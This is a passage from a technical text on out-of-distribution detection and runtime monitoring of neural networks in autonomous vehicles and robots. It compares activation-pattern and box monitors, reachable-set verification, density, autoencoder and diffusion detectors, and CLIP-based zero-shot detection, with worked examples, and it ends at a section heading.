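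Weights help most where rules have exceptions. On a dataset of faces, strict rules gave an AUROC of 0.51 and weighted rules gave 0.84. Nobody had written rules for faces, so an algorithm searched for rules that separated faces from a set of textures. The rules it found include "everyone is young" and "anyone wearing lipstick has grey hair". Weights can be negative, so satisfying a rule may count as evidence that an input is OOD. An assessor can read such rules but could not justify them from knowledge of faces. The search also needs OOD examples, and when Kirchheim and Ortmeier used random noise as the examples, the resulting monitor did worse than the same detector without rules.

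### Patterns and boxes inside the network

Researchers in formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs, have built monitors from the values of a network's neurons. Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, record only whether each neuron in a layer close to the output is on (1) or off (0). After training, they run the training images through the network and store, for each class, the patterns of the images it classified correctly. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if an input's pattern is not among those stored for the predicted class.

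Exact matching would reject too many ordinary inputs, so the store also includes patterns that differ from a recorded one in at most γ neurons. If the recorded pattern is 001 and γ is 1, the monitor also accepts 101, 011 and 000. With 40 neurons and γ = 2, each recorded pattern adds up to 820 others, out of about a trillion possible patterns.

An alarm guarantees that no correctly classified training image of the predicted class produced a pattern within γ neurons of the new one. This guarantee needs no assumption about probability, only that the network and the stored patterns haven't changed since the developers built the monitor. An alarm doesn't show that the input is OOD or that the network's answer is wrong. The table gives Cheng and colleagues' results on ordinary handwritten digits, of which the network misread 1.19%. The last column is the product of the first two percentages in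 each row, divided by this error rate.

| γ | Images with an alarm | Share of those the network misread | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.66% | 10.70% | 69% |
| 1 | 2.01% | 21.89% | 37% |
| 2 | 0.60% | 31.66% | 16% |

The guarantee holds in every row, although the monitor catches 69% of the errors in one row and 16% in another. Even at γ = 2, about two in three alarms were for digits that the network had classified correctly.

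On-off patterns discard the size of each neuron's value. Henzinger, Lukina and Schilling (2019), in *Outside the Box*, keep the range of values instead, in the monitor that Guérin and colleagues later tested. They build the monitor as follows:

1. Run the trained network on the labelled training images and keep those it classifies correctly.
2. For each class, collect the values of the neurons in the watched layer.
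3. Group similar sets of values into clusters, since images of one class may fall into several separate regions.
4. For each cluster, store the lowest and highest value of every neuron. These limits form a box.
5. At run time, accept the network's answer if the new values lie inside one of the boxes for the predicted class, and otherwise raise an alarm.

Their example has a layer of two neurons and two classes, here called A and B. Four correctly classified images of class A give the values (0.30, 0.45), (0.38, 0.51), (0.40, 0.48) and (0.52, 0.48). The box for A therefore runs from 0.30 to 0.52 on the first neuron and from 0.45 to 0.51 on the second. Five images of class B give a box that runs from 0 to 0.04 on the first neuron and from 0.27 to 0.39 on the second.

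Suppose a new image produces (0.20, 0.42). This point lies outside both boxes, so the monitor rejects the image whatever class the network predicts. An image at (0.02, 0.30) passes if the network predicts B but not if it predicts A. An image at (0.52, 0.45) passes as A because it is at a corner of A's box, although no training image was close to that point.

Henzinger and colleagues state two guarantees. First, the monitor never rejects an input that was used to build its boxes. Second, if the boxes have "converged", meaning that no further input of a known class would enlarge them, the monitor rejects an input only when the predicted class is wrong. No finite dataset can show that the boxes have converged. To simulate convergence, they added the test images of known classes to the data used to build the boxes, then tested on the same images. False alarms disappeared, as the first guarantee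 implies.

A weaker guarantee holds without convergence. Suppose n images define a single box for d neurons, and a new image is exchangeable with them. The chance that the new image sets a new minimum or maximum on a given neuron is at most 2/(n + 1), so the chance of a false alarm is at most 2d/(n + 1). This bound is about 1.3% with 40 neurons and 6,000 images, and about 17% with 84 neurons and 1,000 images. The n images should not come from the network's training set, because training can make their neuron values unusually regular. The bound may help explain why Henzinger and colleagues had to enlarge the boxes by 10% for traffic signs, where they had fewer than 1,000 training images per class.

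None of these guarantees limits missed detections. An unfamiliar image can produce values inside a box, and Henzinger and colleagues suggest running another kind of detector in parallel to catch such images.

Boxes are quick to check. On a laptop, their monitor took less than a millisecond per image. On-off patterns need more memory, and in their tests the patterns of an 84-neuron layer did not fit into 8 GB. Cheng and colleagues avoided this problem on traffic signs by monitoring only a quarter of the neurons, chosen by their influence on the output.

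Later work tries to reduce false alarms from tiny changes in the input. *Provably-Robust Runtime Monitoring of Neuron Activation Patterns* (2020) stores every pattern that an input could produce if its features at an earlier layer differ by at most Δ from those of a training image. Such inputs therefore cannot raise an alarm. The method can also use two bits per neuron to record which of four intervals its value falls in. *Runtime Monitoring DNN-Based Perception* (2023) notes that counting differing bits then loses its physical meaning, because a one-bit difference no longer corresponds to one neuron switching on or off.

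### The planned motion

Online verification checks what the vehicle is about to do. *Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl et al., 2020) applies this to the module that plans the vehicle's path. A later paper by Stahl and Diermeyer, listed in the survey *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge* (2022), implements it for an autonomous race car.

A monitor can carry out such a check by computing reachable sets. The reachable set of a vehicle at a given time contains every position it could occupy by then, given its current state and limits on how it can accelerate, brake and steer. If the space the car will occupy never overlaps the reachable set of another road user, no permitted behaviour by that road user can cause a collision.

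Suppose a car drives at 20 metres a second, 50 metres behind a lorry that is moving at 15. The plan is to hold this speed for one second, after which the car can brake at 6 m/s². The car would need 20 metres for the first second and 20² / (2 × 6) = 33.3 metres to stop, 53.3 metres in all. If the lorry can brake at no more than 8 m/s², it will travel at least 15² / (2 × 8) = 14.1 metres before it stops. Its rear will then be at least 64.1 metres from where the front of the car is now. The plan leaves at least 10.7 metres to spare, so the check passes.

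The conclusion follows from five assumptions:

- The measured distance and speeds are correct, or the check allows for their largest possible error.
- Perception has reported every object that the car could hit.
- Other road users stay within the assumed limits.
- The car's brakes and steering perform as modelled.
- The check and the fallback finish in time.

In the driving simulator that Cai and Koutsoukos used, heavy rain caused an error of almost 11 metres in one distance estimate. If the lorry is really 39 metres ahead instead of 50, its rear could stop 53.1 metres from the car's present position, and the car would hit it even though the arithmetic in the check was correct. If perception fails to report a person in a wheelchair, the check can approve a path through that person.

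A verified path is therefore evidence that the action is safe if perception is correct, but not that the input was familiar. The plan is safe if the distance and speeds are right, even if the lorry is of a type absent from the training data. A plan to drive too close would fail the check even on a familiar road behind a familiar lorry. OOD detection is relevant to the first two assumptions. Developers estimate the largest perception error from test data, and that estimate may not hold for unfamiliar inputs. The system can respond to an OOD alarm by using a wider margin or no longer relying on the check.

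The same calculation can decide when to take control away from a learned controller. In the simplex architecture, an unverified learned controller normally drives, and at every step a switch chooses between it and a simpler safety controller. The switch allows the learned controller's next command only if the safety controller could still stop the car safely afterwards. If a car is approaching a wall at 20 metres a second and each step lasts 0.1 seconds, holding that speed for one step takes the car 2 metres closer. Stopping takes another 33.3 metres, so the switch allows the command only if the wall is more than 35.3 metres away.

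The proof works by induction. If the car starts in a state from which it can stop, and the switch never allows a step that would remove this option, the car can always stop. The proof covers any command the learned controller might give, so nobody has to analyse that controller. But if both controllers and the switch take the distance to the wall from the same camera network, a wrong distance makes all three fail. A separate radar would make them less likely to fail together.

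### A bound from sampling

In *PAC-Based Formal Verification for Out-of-Distribution Data Detection*, Prashant and Easwaran (2022) aim to bound the detector's own errors. They use a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and apply conformal constraints to the image features that these numbers represent. They then sample from the distribution of latent codes and estimate the error from the constraint violations. This gives a "probably approximately correct" (PAC) guarantee that, for a δ chosen by the user, the detection error on unfamiliar inputs is at most ε with confidence 1 − δ. They checked the bound with images from the CARLA driving simulator.

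The number of samples needed to support such a claim depends on ε, δ and the number of errors found. If the samples are independent and none produces an error, the rule of three generalizes to n ≥ ln(1/δ) / ε for any confidence level 1 − δ. For example, showing that the error rate is at most 0.1% with 99.9% confidence takes about 6,900 samples. If the detector does make errors, estimating their rate to within one percentage point with 95% confidence takes about 18,400 samples under Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound for averages. It is far easier to draw this many latent codes than to film this many separate fog banks.

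Prashant and Easwaran's bound applies only to the distribution from which the samples came. It covers the road only if that distribution represents the unfamiliar inputs the car will meet and the autoencoder encodes them differently from familiar images. The impossibility results of Fang and colleagues do not contradict the bound, because they concern learning to detect OOD inputs across whole families of distributions, while the bound concerns one detector and one way of sampling. *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation* (2025) seeks a guarantee for reinforcement learning by estimating how one state leads to the next.

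### How far certification reaches

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka argue that a monitor is easier to certify if its guarantee doesn't involve probabilities, because any probabilistic claim would rest on test data that will probably differ from what a car meets on real roads. The argument is sound for their guarantee, but that guarantee only covers which patterns occurred in training. Whether an unseen pattern is a useful warning is still a statistical question. They chose γ by measuring errors on a validation set they expected to resemble operation, so the same difference between test data and real roads undermines that choice.

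Certification is most convincing when a rule's inputs come from a source with a known error. A manufacturer can test a roll sensor and state its accuracy, which nobody can do for a colour network on images unlike those it was trained on. The landing-cone and traffic-sign monitors both apply readable rules, but the evidence for the landing-cone monitor is much stronger because its rules don't depend on a neural network.

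Even with perfect sensors, a monitor enforces only the rules someone has written. For example, a low sun on a clear day can shine straight into the landing camera while the aircraft meets every condition in its operational design domain (ODD). When Kirchheim and Ortmeier used only a few of the 43 traffic-sign rules, their monitor was barely better than chance. Traffic law provides a complete list of sign colours and shapes, but there is no comparable list of everything that can go wrong with a camera image.

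Cheng, Wu and colleagues start from requirements on the detector instead of a method. Let A be the set of inputs that the detector accepts, H the inputs from the operating conditions that people have specified for the system, and C the inputs on which the network is certain. They require every accepted input to lie in both H and C (A ⊆ H and A ⊆ C). Because the network's own confidence can be too high, they propose measuring certainty by checking that the answer is correct and then adding small random changes to the input to see how the network responds. Engineers can check the two requirements separately, and a single accepted input from outside H or C is a counterexample.

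A detector that rejects everything meets both requirements, so a safety case must also limit how much the detector reduces availability. Rules can help with H. If the system accepts an input only when both the landing-cone monitor and a learned detector accept it, no accepted input can come from outside the cone, provided the sensors are accurate. Proof is difficult for conditions that no sensor reports and for C as a whole, and Cheng, Wu and colleagues recommend statistical hypothesis tests instead.

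Such tests need data from outside the permitted conditions. Cheng, Wu and colleagues suggest first selling the sensors as part of a driver-assistance feature, which owners use in all kinds of weather. The manufacturer would collect data from the fleet for a year or so before enabling automated driving in a restricted domain. If the automated mode excludes snow, for example, this data would include natural examples of it. It would include few examples of hazards that occur less than once a year across the fleet. The test for certainty has a similar gap, because small random changes to a clear image do not show how the network will respond to fog.

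## Density and generative models

A detector based on a density model flags any input that is improbable under the model, so nobody has to list in advance what can go wrong. Generative models, which learn to produce new examples like the training data, provide other scores, such as how well the model reconstructs an input. Both approaches can work from in-distribution (ID) data alone, but both tend to fail on unfamiliar images that are simpler than the training images.

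### Estimating density directly

A Gaussian mixture describes the training data as a weighted sum of K bell-shaped components:

p(x) = Σ_k π_k N(x; μ_k, Σ_k)

Component k of the mixture has weight π_k, mean μ_k and covariance matrix Σ_k. Hodge and colleagues describe a monitor that fits such a mixture to data from a robot's healthy operation and scores new inputs by their average log probability.

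Suppose a motor idles 70% of the time, drawing about 1 ampere, and otherwise lifts, drawing about 5. Under a mixture of two Gaussians with standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.5, the log density is 0.3 at 1 ampere, −1.4 at 5 and −9.4 at 3, so a reading of 3 stands out although it lies between two normal values. A single Gaussian fitted to the same data would not flag it. Averaging the log density over many readings can hide a brief fault, because one reading of 3 amperes among 99 idle ones lowers the average by only 0.1.

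A mixture model can also predict some measurements from others. *Multimodal Anomaly Detection with a Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) uses one at every step of a robot's task to infer the expected values of certain features from the other features, and how much those values normally vary. The same reading can then be normal during one movement and abnormal during another.

Images are too large for this method. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so a full covariance matrix for a single component has about 4.7 million separate entries.

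A normalising flow handles images by training an invertible network f, which turns each input x into a code z of the same size. Training makes the codes of the training data resemble samples from a standard Gaussian. The change-of-variables formula then gives the density of x:

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det ∂f/∂x|

The first term measures how ordinary the code is. The second corrects for how f stretches or squeezes the space around x. In one dimension, if f doubles all distances near x, the inputs there are packed twice as tightly as their codes, so the density at x is twice the density at z.

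The determinant is slow to compute for an arbitrary network, so most flows use coupling layers. A coupling layer splits its input into halves a and b, keeps b, and replaces a with a·exp(s(b)) + t(b), where s and t are neural networks. The log determinant is the sum of the outputs of s, and inverting the layer takes a subtraction and a division.

A flow can also model a classifier's features instead of pixels, as Feng and colleagues did in 2023 with an object classifier. The flow then has far fewer numbers to model, but the detector depends on the classifier's features, so the two can fail together.

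### Higher density for unfamiliar images

In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a flow called Glow on one set of images and measured the density it assigned to another. They reported the results in bits per dimension, the negative base-2 log density divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower number means a higher density.

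| Training set | Test images from the same set | Test images from another set |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN, house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST, handwritten digits) |

In both rows the unfamiliar images have the higher density. The gap between CIFAR-10 and SVHN is 1.075 bits per value, or about 3,300 bits per image. A detector that rejected low-density images would reject most of the familiar CIFAR-10 images before it rejected a typical SVHN image.

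The whole distribution of SVHN densities is shifted upwards, so a few extreme images do not explain the result. The effect was present throughout training, so stopping early would not have avoided it. It also appeared in two other kinds of generative model, PixelCNNs and variational autoencoders, and in flows trained on faces or on ImageNet. However, a flow trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density than SVHN images.

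The second term of the formula seemed to cause the paradox. SVHN images scored slightly lower than CIFAR-10 images on the first term, as they should, but much higher on the second. Nalisnick and colleagues therefore trained a flow whose second term is the same for every input, but the paradox remained.

A better explanation is that the average number of bits per dimension is the sum of the images' entropy, which measures how unpredictable they are, and a penalty for the mismatch between the images and the model. A Glow model trained on SVHN uses 2.057 bits per dimension for SVHN test images, so their entropy is at most that. The CIFAR-10 model's penalty for SVHN images is therefore at least 0.33 bits per dimension. Despite this penalty, the model gives SVHN images a higher likelihood than CIFAR-10 images because they are so much more predictable. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*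 (2021) likewise notes that the paradox arises particularly when the new data are simpler than the training set.

Geometry makes the result less surprising. A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions is densest at the origin, but a sample's squared distance from the origin is the sum of 3,072 squared coordinates, each of which averages 1. Samples therefore lie near radius √3072 ≈ 55.4, and about 95% of them fall between 54.0 and 56.8. The density at the origin is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at radius 55.4, yet practically no sample lands near the origin, because the region around it has so little volume. Statisticians call the thin shell where the samples lie the typical set.

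If each dimension is a pixel value measured from its mean, the origin is the average image, which is often close to uniform grey. This image has the highest density under the model, but a camera would almost never record it. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) describes a milder case, in which the unfamiliar data have the same mean as the training data but lower variance. In the Gaussian example, samples with half the standard deviation lie near radius 27.7, and their log density is about 1,150 higher than that of ordinary samples.

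Fog lowers the contrast of a camera image, so a density detector on raw pixels may score a foggy frame as more normal than a clear one. For a safety case, this error is worse than a random one because it would occur in every fog bank.

### Three repairs

*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) presents a test that flags inputs whose density is too high or too low. For a single image, the score is the absolute difference between its log density and the average log density of ID data. The test detected the unfamiliar images in several of the hard cases from the 2018 paper.

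The test still reduces the whole image to one number. In the Gaussian example, the point (55.4, 0, 0, …, 0) has exactly the density of a typical sample, so the test accepts it, although a value 55 standard deviations from the mean is practically impossible. An unfamiliar image can pass in the same way if its simplicity raises its density by as much as its strangeness lowers it.

Later measurements are discouraging. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) compared 13 detectors on 12 pairs of image datasets. The typicality test had an average AUROC of 0.70. It scored 0.71 at telling house numbers from CIFAR-10 images, but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, at telling faces from CIFAR-10 images.

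The complexity correction, which Serrà and colleagues proposed in *Input Complexity and Out-of-Distribution Detection with Likelihood-Based Generative Models* (2020), compensates for simple images. It compresses each image with an ordinary file format such as PNG and subtracts the compressed size L(x), in bits, from the model's own bit count:

S(x) = −log₂ p(x) − L(x)

Suppose the model needs 3.5 bits per value for a familiar photograph and the compressor needs 5.5, for a score of −2.0. For a house number the figures are 2.4 and 3.6, for a score of −1.2, so the house number now correctly has the higher score. But when Javid and colleagues applied the correction to the likelihoods of a diffusion model, the average AUROC was 0.576, compared with 0.584 without it. This shows that the correction is not a general remedy, though it may still help flows.

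*Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ren et al., 2019) replaces the compressor with a second generative model, trained on corrupted copies of the training data so that it learns the general background statistics but little about the subject. The score is log p(x) − log p₀(x), where p₀ is the second model's density, and a low score flags the input as out-of-distribution. If both models give the background the same density, the background's contribution cancels and only the subject affects the score.

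The ratio is a sensible way to look for new classes. It is less suited to fog or darkness, because these change the background statistics, and the subtraction may remove the evidence needed to detect them. Someone also has to choose how strongly to corrupt the data, which is hard without OOD examples. Javid and colleagues did not include likelihood ratios in their comparison, so it provides no evidence on whether the ratios work better than the other two repairs.

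### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder scores an input x without estimating a density. The score is the squared error ‖x − x̂‖² between x and its reconstruction x̂, and developers usually set the threshold at a high quantile of the errors on held-out ID data. Borg and colleagues use a reconstruction error in a pedestrian emergency-braking system.

The network has a bottleneck between its encoder and decoder, a code with far fewer numbers than the input. The code has room only for what the network needs to rebuild the training data, but a tiny linear autoencoder shows why this may be enough to rebuild unfamiliar inputs too. Suppose it stores one number c for each image and rebuilds the image as m + c·v, where m is the average training image and v is a fixed pattern of brightening. Across the training images, c has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

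- A blank frame equal to m has c = 0, and the network rebuilds it perfectly.
- A glaring frame equal to m + 10v has c = 10, and the network rebuilds it perfectly too, although no training image was nearly so bright.

Autoencoders used in practice are nonlinear, but one that can reconstruct edges and smooth surfaces can reconstruct many images composed of them. A frame with little detail also gives the network less to reconstruct incorrectly. Reconstruction error therefore tends to be low for the same simple images to which density models assign a high density.

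*Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-Distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance* (Denouden et al., 2018) adds the distance between an input's code and the training codes to the reconstruction error. This catches the glaring frame, whose code is ten standard deviations from the mean, but misses the blank frame because its code lies at the centre of the training codes. Other detectors draw a one-class boundary around the codes.

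A variational autoencoder turns each input into a distribution over codes, usually a Gaussian with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ for each number j in the code. During training, a penalty keeps this distribution close to a standard Gaussian. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another:

KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − 1 − ln σⱼ²)

The divergence can also serve as the score. For a code with one number and σ = 0.5, it is 0.4 if μ is 0.5 and 8.3 if μ is 4. Hodge and colleagues describe a video detector that uses this score with optical flow, the apparent motion between frames. Only the encoder has to run, which saves time. However, an image with little information can produce a distribution close to the standard Gaussian, and so receive a low score.

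The threshold for a large error can also depend on what the system is doing. For a robot that feeds people, Park and colleagues combined a variational autoencoder with a network that retains information from earlier sensor readings, and varied the threshold with the estimated stage of the task.

### Looking ahead

Most detectors judge the present input. Isaku, Sartaj and Ali (2025), in *Digital Twin-based Out-of-Distribution Detection in Autonomous Vessels*, present ODDIT, which tries to judge where a vessel will be up to a minute later. Its digital twin, a model that runs alongside the real vessel, works in three steps:

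1. A recurrent network reads the last 60 states, recorded one second apart, together with controls such as the rudder angle. It predicts the next 60 states, each a list of speeds, turning rates and angles.
2. An autoencoder rebuilds each predicted state.
3. ODDIT raises an alarm if the error exceeds the mean training error plus three standard deviations.

The recurrent network extrapolates from the vessel's motion, so it cannot predict an ocean current that has not yet reached the vessel. ODDIT can therefore give early warning only of the current's effects, once the current has begun to disturb that motion.

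Isaku and colleagues tested it on five simulated vessels, with each disturbance lasting two minutes. The false-alarm rates in the table are FPR95 values.

| Disturbance | AUROC | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the position sensors | 0.94 to 1.00 | 1% to 17% |
| Rudder at 40° to 50° instead of 10° to 30° | 0.92 to 0.99 | 3% to 35% |
| Current of 0.65 m/s instead of 0.5 m/s | above 0.99 | below 0.3% |

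The current was easy to detect because it changed several motions at once. The 35% false-alarm rate comes from the Remus 100, an underwater vehicle 1.6 metres long, with its rudder at 50°. If the detector checks one state per second, that rate produces about 21 false alarms a minute.

The autoencoder does not always improve detection. When Isaku and colleagues replaced it with the plain difference between the predicted and actual states, the detector did equally well on currents and better on the Remus 100's rudder faults. The plain difference can't be computed until the actual state is known, so ODDIT's main advantage should be its warning time, which neither AUROC nor the false-alarm rate measures.

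The threshold also needs a different justification. Isaku and colleagues say that it catches more OOD states in exchange for a few more false alarms, but a threshold three standard deviations above the mean does the opposite. If the errors on normal states were Gaussian, only about 0.1% of them would exceed it. Errors from milder disturbances could also stay below it. The figures in the table do not test this choice, because neither measure depends on the threshold.

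### Diffusion models

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from training images. A detector can add noise to a test image, let the model remove it and measure how far the result is from the original. This distance is another reconstruction error, in which noise, rather than a bottleneck, discards information from the image. Javid and colleagues show that the error can be lower for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones.

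The best possible denoiser predicts the average of the training images that could have produced the noisy input, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose every training image is either day (−1) or night (+1), and dusk (0) is unfamiliar. With heavy noise, the denoiser cannot distinguish day from night, so it predicts something near dusk. When the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the average squared error is about 0.80 for day and night images but only 0.17 for dusk. When the standard deviation is 0.5, dusk correctly has the larger error, at 0.64 compared with 0.07 for day and night.

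Javid and colleagues prove that the average error for unfamiliar images, minus that for familiar ones, is the sum of two terms. The first is a mismatch term, which is never negative. The second is the difference in how hard the two kinds of image are to denoise, which can be positive or negative. If the unfamiliar images are easy enough to denoise, the second term outweighs the first, and the unfamiliar images have the lower average error. This is much the same failure as the likelihood paradox.

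The paper's own detector, DUO, adds a second signal. It nudges the noisy image in 32 random directions, forwards and backwards, and measures how strongly the features in a middle layer respond. Near dusk, a small change can shift the denoiser's prediction towards day or night, so the response should be larger there. DUO combines the two signals in a weighted sum, using ID data to set both the scaling and the weights.

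In the theory, the second signal is always higher for OOD examples like dusk than for ID examples like day and night, but the difference can be very small. At a noise level of 1, the denoiser's average response in the example is 0.61 for dusk and 0.45 for day and night. At a noise level of 2, where reconstruction is most misleading, the figures are 0.21 and 0.20. DUO therefore measures the response only at low to intermediate noise. The theory describes the denoiser's output, whereas DUO measures a middle layer, which it selects by testing how well each layer separates ID images from rotated or flipped copies.

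The table gives the average AUROC of each of the eight diffusion detectors over the 12 dataset pairs. Javid and colleagues timed six of them on an Nvidia A100, a data-centre processor.

| Detector | What it measures | Average AUROC | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMD (2023) | Error after the model fills in missing parts | 0.771 | 190.85 |
| DDPM-OOD (2023) | Reconstruction error at many noise levels | 0.817 | 3.62 |
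| DiffPath (2024) | Shape of the path between image and noise | 0.784 | 0.29 |
| DiffPathV2 (2025) | Shape of the path between image and noise | 0.810 | – |
| GEPC (2026) | Consistency when the image is transformed | 0.784 | 0.15 |
| SCOPED (2026) | Curvature of the learned density | 0.756 | – |
| EigenScore (2026) | Uncertainty about the denoised image | 0.838 | 9.48 |
| DUO (2026) | Reconstruction error and feature response | 0.897 | 0.28 |

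None of the six keeps up with a camera at ten frames a second. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 4 metres while DUO scores one image, 130 metres while EigenScore does, and more than 2.6 kilometres while LMD does. DUO runs the network 197 times per image. The 192 runs for the nudges can be done in parallel, but a vehicle's computer probably has less capacity for that than an A100. The times matter less for a slow-moving vessel or for checking recorded data.

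Six of the eight detectors did worse than chance on at least one pair, which the averages don't show. DUO's lowest AUROC was 0.544, with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set and faces as the unfamiliar one. DiffPath reached 0.887 on that pair, but only 0.328 when house numbers were familiar and faces unfamiliar. DUO's developers ran the comparison, and none of its 12 pairs involves fog, darkness or road scenes. The results are good evidence that reconstruction error alone is unreliable, but weak evidence that DUO would make a car safer.

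### Artificial unfamiliar data

Generative models can also supply the OOD examples that most developers lack. A developer then trains a separate detector to tell these examples from ID data. Hodge and colleagues describe several ways to make them:

- Dionelis and colleagues use a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces examples and another tries to tell them from real ones, to create samples at the edge of the ID data.
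- Dream-Box uses a diffusion model to put unfamiliar objects into images. People can look at the results, which helps them understand how the detector fails.
- FodFoM combines several large pre-trained models. It generates images that resemble the known classes without belonging to them, and makes background images by blurring the known objects out of real ones.

The objection to generated data is that they have the same gaps as their source. A generator trained only on images of clear weather has no information about how fog affects a particular camera. A large pre-trained model has been trained on far more images, but most are photographs that people chose to keep, and these may include few frames from a failing sensor. The detector's developers also choose what to generate, so a hazard that nobody thought of is likely to be missing from both the generated and the real data. Real OOD examples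 have the same weakness if they cover too few kinds of input.

In two dimensions, the examples need not resemble real hazards. If they surround the ID data closely enough, the detector learns a boundary that also excludes everything beyond them. But the number of directions to cover grows very quickly with the number of dimensions. Twenty properties that can each be normal or abnormal give more than a million combinations. A learned boundary can easily miss some of these directions. Li and colleagues' classifier with an "other" class, for example, recognised bottles as "other" but not hamsters.

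Generated examples can also be wrong in the opposite direction, as when an image meant to show an unfamiliar sign happens to show a rare but valid one. The detector then learns to raise an alarm on that valid sign. The detector may also learn to recognise the generator's artefacts, such as unnatural textures, which real unfamiliar images lack. Testing on more images from the same generator would not reveal this reliance on artefacts. A safety case can therefore use generated data to justify how the developers trained a detector, but they have to measure the detector's miss rate on real unfamiliar inputs that were not used to develop either the generator or the detector.

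## Foundation-model detectors

Developers can usually name some unfamiliar objects even when they have no images of them, and a model that connects images with text can turn those names into a detector. Foundation models have also learned from far more images than a car maker is likely to collect, so their embeddings may separate familiar scenes from unfamiliar ones better than those of a network trained for one task. However, the detector's developers did not choose the foundation model's training data and often can't inspect it, which is a drawback for a safety case.

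### Images and texts in one space

CLIP has two networks, one that turns an image into an embedding and one that turns a text into an embedding of the same length. OpenAI trained them together on 400 million captioned images from the internet, so that an image's embedding lies closer to that of its own caption than to those of other captions. The embedding of a horse photograph therefore lies closer to that of "a photo of a horse" than to that of "a photo of a car". The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) contrasts this with the usual image-only detector, whose single encoder learns from in-distribution data.

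Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021), in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection*, used CLIP as a zero-shot detector, which means that it needs no training images for the task. It needs only a list of the ID classes and a list of things that might appear instead:

1. Compute the similarity sᵢ between the image's embedding and the embedding of each name on both lists.
2. Apply a softmax to all the similarities together. They often differ by only a few hundredths, so CLIP multiplies them by about 100 first: pᵢ = exp(100 sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(100 sⱼ).
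3. Add up the probabilities of the outlier names. The sum is the OOD score.

Suppose the ID classes are car, pedestrian and bicycle, and the developer lists horses and mattresses as possible outliers. The table gives invented similarities for three images.

| Name | Image of a pedestrian | Image of a horse | Image of a boat on a trailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car (ID) | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| Pedestrian (ID) | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
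| Bicycle (ID) | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Horse (outlier) | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Mattress (outlier) | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| OOD score | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.06 |

The detector rejects the horse but accepts the boat, because "car" fits the boat better than either outlier name does. Without the outlier names, the probabilities of the ID names would always add up to 1, so the detector would need another score, such as the maximum softmax probability. For the horse, this would be 0.67, the probability of "pedestrian".

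Fort and colleagues found that giving CLIP the names of outlier classes can greatly improve detection. With only the CIFAR-100 class names, CLIP separated CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 0.69. Adding the ten CIFAR-10 names raised this to 0.95. When the unfamiliar images were house numbers, adding the word "number" raised the AUROC from 0.93 to 0.997. The near-OOD result, for CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, is an AUROC, although Hodge and colleagues report it as an accuracy of over 90%.

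The test also gave the detector the exact names of the classes it had to reject, so the result shows how well CLIP performs with a perfect list of unfamiliar objects. A car maker that had such a list in advance could also collect pictures of those objects.

Later methods try to reduce the guesswork in the list. *Exposing Outlier Exposure* (2022) adds one generic text, "a photo of something". If that text's similarity to the boat were 0.23, the boat's score would rise from 0.06 to 0.30. *Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection with Outlier Label Exposure* (Ding, 2024) starts from a large and varied set of outlier names and condenses their embeddings into a few prototypes. Many of these lie far from the ID classes, so the method also generates prototypes between them and those classes. NegPrompt, which Hodge and colleagues describe, uses ID images to learn "negative" prompts for the known classes,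 so it needs no outlier names. All three can still miss an object that resembles an ID class more than it resembles any of the negative texts.

### Clusters, distances and disagreement

A detector can also use the image embeddings without any class names. Hodge and colleagues describe three ways to do this.

Greer and Trivedi group the CLIP embeddings of driving scenes into clusters and flag any image that falls outside all of them. Because CLIP also embeds text, an engineer can describe the scenes of interest in words, such as clear, bright and open roads, and look for images that don't match. A written description is much easier to review than a region of an embedding space. But one embedding summarises the whole frame, so a child lying on a clear, bright and open road may change it very little.

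Heng and Soh look for covariate shift because models derived from CLIP lose accuracy when conditions change. They measure the Mahalanobis distance between new embeddings and familiar ones, which can reveal a gradual shift. Their method needs no fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a pre-trained model to a task.

The third method, PViT, compares a classifier's logits with those of a pre-trained model and flags the input if they differ too much. For example, a classifier might give an image of a dog a 97% probability of being a truck, while the pre-trained model splits its probability almost evenly between car and truck. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence would accept the image, but PViT would flag it because the two models disagree. PViT would miss the dog if both models favoured "truck" equally strongly.

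Hodge and colleagues consider the comparison interpretable because it can show an operator whether the model is confident or uncertain. However, it doesn't show which of the two models is wrong, and an ordinary input will also cause an alarm if only the pre-trained model gets it wrong. Building the classifier by fine-tuning the same pre-trained model is also likely to increase the number of errors the two models share.

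### A benchmark on driving scenes

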